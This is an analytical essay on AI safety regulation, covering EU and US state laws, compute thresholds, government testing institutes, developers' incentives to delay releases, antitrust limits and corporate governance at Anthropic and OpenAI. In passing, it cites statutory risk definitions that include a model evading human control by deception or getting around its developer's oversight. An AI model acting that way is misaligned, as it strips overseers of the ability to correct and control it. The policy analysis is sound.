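# How the differing aims of AI regulators and AI companies shape safety requirements

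## Who makes AI safety rules and whom they bind

AI safety requirements are government rules that oblige the companies building the most capable AI models to assess, limit, report or disclose the risks of those models. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws of this kind, and the US and British governments run centres that test models with the companies' consent. Governments have a public mandate, while companies must respond to investors, customers and competitors as well as pursue their own stated missions. If a company's model causes harm, people outside the company may bear much of the damage. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and it is the usual reason for regulation.

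### Which models the laws cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave an early definition. It covered highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon or evading human control by deception. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so the definition included models that could be dangerous rather than only those proven to be, which would have made it apply too late. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too loose for a statute and suggested starting with a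 cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training.

Legislators took that route. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For a language model, engineers usually estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each parameter and token, training takes roughly two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it, which gives the six. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

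That figure falls between the European and American thresholds. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for model providers, repeats the EU AI Act's presumption that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Three states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Otherwise, a developer could stop the original run just under the threshold and do the rest of the training afterwards. The states also reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

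The threshold is a total number of operations, not a rate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, mistakenly defines the unit as operations per second. A law that copied this definition would regulate how fast the hardware runs.

### What developers test and what they write down

Computation only helps identify which models are worth examining. Finding out what a model can do requires a capability evaluation. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes safety evaluations as tests across a range of tasks that show a system's behavior and capabilities relevant to risks such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse. In practice, testers choose a danger, such as help with cyberattacks, and build tasks that an attacker would have to master, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing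 code that exploits it. They give the model suitable tools, let it try the tasks, and score its attempts, often against the performance of human experts.

A high score shows that the model has the capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt or additional tools may bring out a skill that the testers missed.

A safety framework is the developer's own document tying such results to action. Its core is conditional: if a model crosses a stated threshold, the company applies stated safeguards before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. The three state laws prescribe almost the same ten topics. A large developer must describe how it

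- draws on national and international standards and on industry best practice;
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and measures models against them;
- applies safeguards according to the results;
- reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updates the framework;
- protects unreleased model weights, the trained parameters, from theft or tampering;
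- identifies and responds to safety incidents;
- makes sure its own staff follow these procedures;
- manages the risks of internal deployment, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

The rules address catastrophic risks. Each state sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The EU's list of risks is longer and, as CSIS notes, includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

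The developer decides where the thresholds sit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier draft of SB 53 prescribed no particular standards for companies' safety plans, and neither does the final text. But under another clause, a large developer is liable to a penalty if it breaks its own plan. The company therefore writes much of the rule that the state enforces against it, and has some reason to write vaguely, since a vague promise is harder to break.

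### Legislator, regulator, tester, customer

"The government" in these matters can mean any of four things, and people often run them together.

Legislators set the safety duties and decide who enforces them. Governors also shape these laws, most visibly in New York, where a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that lawmakers promptly amend it. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, which ended up similar to California's law. Congress had passed no comparable federal statute by mid-2026.

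A regulator with enforcement powers can compel a company to act and punish it for refusing. The clearest example is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it also oversees softer instruments, such as codes of practice, that explain what those rules mean. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers as requesting documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines. The American states divide enforcement between a body that receives reports and an attorney general who takes companies to court.

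| Jurisdiction | Who receives reports | Who can penalise | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General, in court | $1 million per violation |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, in court; the office itself for missing or false registration details | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
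| Illinois | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | Attorney General, in court; the agency itself for missing or false registration details | Same as New York |

The 3% figure takes over once a company's turnover passes €500 million. At €10 billion the European ceiling is €300 million.

California's Office of Emergency Services is mainly a disaster agency. It receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal deployment, but SB 53 gives it no power to impose fines. New York's office is closer to an ordinary regulator, since it can write further rules, including new reporting duties, and charges its running costs to developers. The Illinois agency also bills developers, and from 2028 each large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year. None of the three statutes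 gives a state agency the AI Office's power to demand access to a model or to order changes in how a developer handles its risks.

The British and American government institutes that test AI models cannot compel companies to cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used in most documents from 2025 and 2026. Araujo and colleagues list the absence of regulatory powers among the defining features of both institutes. Both get access to models through agreements with companies, and CSIS reports that by mid-2026 the American institute had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,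 Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The institutes therefore need the companies' goodwill, and Araujo and colleagues record critics' worry that this closeness could affect their impartiality. Commentators often group the AI Office with the institutes because it also evaluates models, but unlike them it has legal powers it can use when a company refuses.

The Commerce Department houses CAISI, which cannot block a model's release, but the department also administers export controls, which can restrict who may use a model. In June 2026 the federal government used those controls to bar non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

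Finally, governments buy AI, and as customers they can write safety terms into a contract or decline to purchase, without any new law. But they also want the product, and their contract terms can conflict with a safety law. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal purchasing office can therefore exempt a company from part of a state safety law, presumably without intending to make safety policy.

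### What regulators do not know, and the risk of capture

All of these bodies except the customer depend on knowing what a model can do, and the developer knows more about that than they do. This information asymmetry begins with the question of which companies the law covers. Developers seldom publish how much computation they use in training, so outsiders estimate it. Using figures that the research group Epoch AI had compiled by May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10²⁶ operations and concluded that California's heaviest duties would reach only xAI and OpenAI. Illinois's law has the same thresholds, but the Washington Examiner's news report *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* named Anthropic among the companies that law binds. The point would be hard to settle without the companies' own records. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this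 difficulty, because SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration, reporting duties and whistleblower protection to give regulators more information about AI development. These measures help regulators learn what the developer knows, but they do less to reveal capabilities the developer has failed to find.

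The asymmetry also leads regulators to seek advice from the industry. Citing earlier legal scholarship, Dickinson (2026) writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, and so turn to experts in the regulated industry. This reliance can easily lead to regulatory capture, in which the industry uses its influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Dickinson quotes the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 statement that regulation is in general "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

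Dickinson attributes capture to unequal stakes. A few companies each stand to gain or lose a great deal from a clause, while the harm from a bad clause is spread thinly over a public that has little reason to organise. Capture can also produce demanding rules, since a rule that only the largest firms can afford to follow may suit them very well. Dickinson, who prefers general law to new technology statutes, particularly fears that outcome.

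Stigler was generalising about how regulation turns out, so evidence that companies shaped a particular rule does not show that the rule is a case of capture. A developer may be right about its own models, and a lawmaker who accepts a sound objection serves the public. In SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and said it was acting because not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. This is consistent with an industry getting its own habits written into law, but equally consistent with a legislature finding a workable practice and requiring the laggards to follow it. Establishing capture requires showing that the rule favours the companies' interests over the public's and that the companies' influence made it so.

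### Chronology

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House voluntary commitments that included testing models before release. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. The next month Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a broader predecessor of SB 53. He then convened the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 set out to follow. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, shortly before the Act's duties for those models began to apply on August 2. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary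 government testing before release. On July 6 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, whose main duties start in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count it as the third such state law and the first to require outside audits. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate breaches of the European duties and to fine the companies responsible (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

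## What AI developers gain and lose from safety measures

Safety measures cost a developer money before and after a release. Longer testing delays sales of a new model, and safeguards on a released model sometimes interrupt customers who are doing nothing wrong. Outsiders can rarely estimate these costs, but Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public lets them make a rough estimate for that company.

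### The cost of waiting

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought short-term at high prices. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

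The press got OpenAI's figures for the same quarter from documents for its investors. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界, repeats them from the *Wall Street Journal*.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
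| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Both adjusted results leave out pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic's also leaves out $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. The revenues are not fully comparable either, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of the income from some of these channels, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

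A company that delays releasing a finished model keeps selling its old one, so it mostly loses sales growth. Anthropic's sales averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter and $185 million a day in the third. If that growth had stopped for 60 days, the company would have lost about $1.1 billion in sales, not counting the effect of any customers leaving for a rival.

Anthropic owes its spending commitments whether or not a particular model comes out on time, so they add nothing to the cost of a single delay. But they total $895 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing for a long time to meet them. It is under less pressure in the short run, because at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, about twice the $70 billion that falls due within a year according to the Associated Press'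 *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in, so it depends more on new funding. In November it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A delayed model could make that fundraising harder.

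Competition makes safety measures more expensive for developers. OpenAI regained momentum in 2026 partly by cutting prices aggressively. Anthropic told investors that its own price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Customers who respond that quickly to prices will presumably respond to a better model too.

Customers also notice safeguards. When both companies released models around the start of September, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop a task, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. That reduction could mean that its filter has become better at distinguishing legitimate questions from dangerous ones, or that it lets more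 of everything through. Customers would be pleased in either case. Investors are watching the same trade-off. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to look for signs that stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

### A delay worth making that the firm will not make

Suppose a firm can release a model today or test it for another 60 days. Waiting costs the firm $2 billion. It also cuts the chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage from 1% to 0.5%. (These are invented numbers, though the $2 billion is of the same order as the estimate for Anthropic above.)

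The gain to society is the fall in the probability times the damage:

(1% − 0.5%) × $500 billion = $2.5 billion

That is more than the $2 billion cost, so the firm should wait. But suppose the firm would have to pay for only $50 billion of the damage. Its own gain from waiting is then

0.5% × $50 billion = $0.25 billion

and it releases. The other $2.25 billion of benefit goes to people outside the firm, which makes it an externality. For waiting to pay, the firm's liability L has to satisfy

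0.5% × L ≥ $2 billion, so L ≥ $400 billion

A firm liable for less than $400 billion goes ahead, even if its managers are careful people who have done the sum correctly.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that testing cuts the risk by half a percentage point. If another 60 days of testing cut it by less than 0.4 points, the benefit to society would fall below $2 billion and the release would be right. A regulator who wants a delay therefore has to show that the extra testing would find or fix something. The firm knows more about that than the regulator does, and has a reason to understate it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said its binding thresholds had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).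 Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Still, a developer that persuaded itself the risk was 0.1% before testing and 0.05% after would wait only if it were liable for at least $4 trillion.

One reply to this example is that L should include everything the firm stands to lose, not just court damages. On this view, the owners of a very valuable company would have reason to wait even if no court awarded damages. Investors in Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to Morningstar. If an accident destroyed 41% of that value, the owners would lose about $400 billion.

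The reply works only if people can trace the accident to the firm, and someone who uses a model to help make a weapon has every reason to hide the model's role. Even when the firm is held responsible, damages and a falling share price can't take more from its owners than their stake in the company, however large the harm. Insurance can't easily cover the rest of the harm. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Without an insurer, nobody charges the firm a higher premium for a riskier release.

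### Two firms in a race

If a second firm has its own model and faces the same choice, a firm that waits while the other releases loses $2 billion in sales, $1.5 billion of which goes to its rival. If both wait, customers have no better model to switch to, so each firm loses only $0.1 billion in postponed sales. A firm that waits also saves $0.25 billion in expected liability, as before. The table gives each firm's gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with both releasing now.

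| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A +0.15, B +0.15 | A −1.75, B +1.5 |
| **A releases** | A +1.5, B −1.75 | A 0, B 0 |

If B waits, A gets $1.5 billion by releasing and $0.15 billion by waiting. If B releases, A gets nothing by releasing and loses $1.75 billion by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing in either case, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both release and get nothing, although each would have got $0.15 billion if both had waited. If the risks of the two models are separate, both waiting would also have reduced the public's expected damage by $5 billion.

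This is why a company may sincerely welcome a rule that it would never follow alone. A rule that holds both firms back moves them from the bottom right of the table to the top left. If A trusts B to comply, A gains $1.35 billion by cheating, so the penalty it expects, after allowing for the chance of escaping detection, must be larger than that to deter it. If A suspects that B will cheat, the figure rises to $1.75 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is negligible compared with either amount.

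Both firms would prefer no rule if waiting together cost each of them $0.3 billion in postponed sales instead of $0.1 billion. If only one firm has a model ready, the other loses little from a general delay and may be the rule's most vocal supporter. A third developer not covered by the rule could also take customers from both.

Developers describe their situation in roughly these terms. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher recounts. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for slower development across the industry, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. Anthropic's securities filing is consistent with the essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic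 Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The filing also presents using AI to speed up AI research as the core of the business plan. A company that expects to lose without that speedup risks much more from a delay than 60 days of sales.

Everyone giving this testimony has a stake in the matter. A company in a real prisoner's dilemma would say that its rivals leave it no choice, but so would a company that simply preferred to release its models. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic was leading the race at the time, and that the concern had not been strong enough to delay the company's stock listing.

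### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some developers' safety frameworks take competitors' behavior into account. When OpenAI published the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. In a later document written for the new Californian and European rules, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

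In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the promise to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. The version in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

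The argument for such clauses is based on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a developer protects almost nobody by holding back its own. This is reasonable for misuse, where an attacker needs only one model that will help. The argument is much weaker for models that might escape their developer's control, because each model is a separate source of accidents. Releasing one doesn't make the next one safer, so two models that each carry an independent 1% risk have a combined risk of almost 2%.

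The clauses also change the race between developers. Two firms that each promise to wait as long as the other does can stay in the top left of the table, if each can see what the other is doing. With five or six developers, a single careless one can release all the others from their promises, and each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable". OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but a developer can meet that condition and still lower its own standard considerably.

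*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, concludes that, on balance, it is slightly better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It also warns that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework also enforces the exceptions in it, including the one this change introduced.

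### Why the companies cannot simply agree to wait

A and B could avoid the outcome in the table by signing a contract, but in the United States that contract could well be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between two firms to hold back their products for 60 days looks much like a cartel restricting output. It would leave customers with weaker models for longer, perhaps at higher prices.

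Good motives are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies could argue that they are setting a safety standard rather than restricting output, and courts treat many industry standards more leniently. An agreement about timing is the least likely to receive that leniency.

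Even public statements carry some legal risk. On September 18, 2026, days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The plaintiffs have a hard case to make because the law requires an actual agreement, not just similar statements from several executives. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue that November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

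Companies face much less antitrust risk when they ask the government for a rule than when they agree on one privately. American courts protect joint lobbying even when the lobbyists hope to profit from it, and a firm that delays a release because a statute requires it has not made an agreement with its rivals. So antitrust law gives developers a reason to seek legislation whether or not they like being regulated. A private pact would also be fragile, because a firm that quietly broke it would gain $1.35 billion in the table, and its partner could hardly sue to enforce an illegal contract.

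### The commercial case for safety

Besides its costs, safety brings developers some commercial benefits. Businesses pay for models that follow instructions and do not leak data or damage databases, and some of the research that makes models more predictable also makes them easier to sell. Liability also gives developers a financial reason to make models safer, up to the limits already described.

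These incentives are strongest for harms that customers notice. A bank can tell within weeks whether a model mishandles its accounts, but not whether the model has a 1% or a 0.5% chance of contributing to a disaster. Most of the damage from a disaster would also fall on other people, so the bank has little reason to pay extra for the safer model. Commercial pressure alone is therefore likely to produce models that are reliable in daily use but under-tested for rare catastrophes.

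Reputation might close part of that gap. The State of AI observes that Anthropic's readiness to talk about extreme risks has helped it stand out from other developers. For years such talk carried little risk for the company. Since the filing, the same warnings are legal statements to investors, and executives can be liable for what they leave out. Reputation also helps with hiring. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its standing on safety, then resigned in September and told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. A developer that uses its principles to recruit people gives them a reason to leave publicly when they think it has abandoned those principles. Such departures harm the company, and a drafter can increase that harm by protecting staff who speak out.

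These motives don't necessarily lead companies to invest much in safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a columnist's rough estimate and depends on which jobs count as safety work, but employing even several times as many people would cost a small fraction of what these companies spend on making models more capable.

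### Whether corporate form changes behavior

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their legal structure lets them put their mission ahead of profit when the two conflict. Gallagher takes up a 2024 argument that it cannot. According to this argument, only large technology companies and investors can supply the money needed to train frontier models. They will not keep funding a company that holds back products for the public good, and without their money and computers, that company cannot stay at the frontier. The companies that remain there are therefore the ones that behave like profit-maximizers, whatever their charters say.

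Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects directors from lawsuits for choosing safety over profit, but it does little to make them choose safety, since under Delaware law only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it.

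Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and hold a special share that elects a majority of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust is meant to ensure, for example, that the company's leaders have reason to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

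The Trust formally chooses four of seven directors, but its majority is not secure. In October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the arrangements for the stock listing, the board's nominating committee can also reject the Trust's choice for one of the four seats and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the Trust. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the worry that stockholders could do so too, and the agreement that would settle the question is still not public.

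Ordinary investors will have almost no say. The seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This counts against the simplest version of the 2024 argument, because investors have invested heavily in a company they cannot control. But they expected large profits, and founder control is not in itself a sign of restraint. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

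The best-known example on the other side of the argument is OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all the employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing, and Altman was back within five days. The board had full legal control of the company but did not control its staff or its computing supply. The episode is an imperfect test of safety against profit, since the directors did not accuse Altman of releasing anything dangerous.

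When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new for-profit company. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have contested the reorganization, obtained a promise that directors would disregard stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. This gives public officials grounds to object if the company breaks that promise. Anthropic has not announced a comparable agreement.

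At least one developer has turned down money on principle. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. In its filing, the company warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or switch to other suppliers. A strict profit-maximizer would probably have given way, though the refusal may also have pleased some customers and recruits. The refusal is weaker evidence about the influence of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the founders held the same views and ran the company. In the same month, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development, citing competition.

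The 2024 argument is about right as a warning, though it doesn't hold for every decision. A company with Anthropic's reserves can afford a $2 billion delay and stay at the frontier, and its structure protects directors who choose to delay. OpenAI has made a firmer legal promise but has much less money to spare. If management at either company judges a risk acceptable, the company's structure doesn't require a delay unless the Trust's directors at Anthropic or the Foundation's committee at OpenAI are willing to overrule management. A case in which either group had delayed a release against management's wishes would be better evidence that these structures work than anything in a charter.

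## What governments want from AI developers

Just as companies weigh profit against their other aims, governments have to balance several public aims: preventing disasters, protecting people's rights, defending the country and keeping the economy growing. A single law is often meant to serve most of these at once, but a rule that helps with one can hinder another. The officials who apply the law then have to decide which aim comes first, usually with little guidance from its text.

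### Aims written into laws and mission statements

The purposes listed in Article 1 of the EU AI Act are to improve the working of the EU's single market, promote the use of trustworthy AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. The single market probably comes first because the EU has broad power to legislate for it but no general power over AI safety. The order of the list is therefore a poor guide to what legislators cared about most.

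California's SB 53 opens with findings that the state leads the world in AI innovation and that AI could bring advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting, before turning to catastrophic risk. The bill analysis *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safer. The law also calls for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support research and widen access to computing power, but work on the plan starts only if the legislature funds it.

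The American and British testing institutes have no such statutes, and ministers have written and rewritten their missions.

| Document | Harms to prevent | Benefits to promote |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 1 | Harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment | Single market, use of trustworthy AI, innovation |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | Innovation, public research, wider access to computing |
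| UK institute, 2023 | Surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI | None in the mission statement |
| UK institute, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Economic growth |
| US institute, 2023–24 | Dangers from advanced models | Trust in AI, and through it adoption and innovation |
| US institute, 2025 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign AI systems | American innovation and dominance in technical standards |

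Both institutes moved in the same direction. When the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and presented the change as a way to "unleash growth". Neither government needed a legislative vote to make its changes.

These aims conflict in ordinary cases. Publishing a dangerous test result informs the public about a risk but may also help attackers find a weakness, which is why SB 53 lets developers redact passages for national security. Monitoring users closely for misuse makes a model safer but intrudes on their privacy. If the legal text does not rank these aims, a new government can change which ones take priority without amending it.

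### Three names for one testing center

The US center now called CAISI has changed its aims more than any other body of its kind. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Araujo and colleagues write that the governments at the summit understood safety mainly as protection against misuse of the most capable models and against losing control of them, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. By 2024 the institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million.

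In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". The center kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, but Lutnick also made it the industry's main point of contact in the federal government and told it to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. Its small staff was now supposed to both examine the companies' products and defend their interests overseas. An official can do both honestly, but a damaging finding about an American model would make the companies' interests harder to defend.

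The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of September 29 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By November the center had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A statement on the administration's website, titled *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance". It says the winner will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits, but does not mention safety from the technology itself.

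A technical office's budget and publications are better evidence of what it does than its name or slogans. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That comes to $2 million for each of the five developers known to have testing agreements with it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in as much as the center's annual budget about every 80 minutes.

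The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A developer may want a strong government tester for public-spirited reasons, but it also benefits because customers trust a good result more when the tester is competent and well known.

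In the autumn of 2026, officials at the center were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Some critics see this as political interference and fear that the White House could alter or mute findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons to please the technology industry. Others expect the center to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

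The critics' fear is slightly better supported. The reports had stopped by August, apparently before the request, so the new arrangement can't explain why they stopped, although the same wish for control might have motivated both. A center gaining influence would probably have a bigger budget, a permanent director or new publications, and by early November it had none of these. But staff shortages or a decision to classify the results could also have stopped the reports, and nobody has identified a finding that the White House changed.

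The center's independence was limited from the start, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. It was protected mostly by custom and by the technical culture of its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An informal reporting line weakens that protection and leaves no order for Congress to examine. A statute could help by requiring the center either to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time or to give Congress a written reason for withholding it, so that doing neither would break the law, whatever the motive.

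### What officials get blamed for

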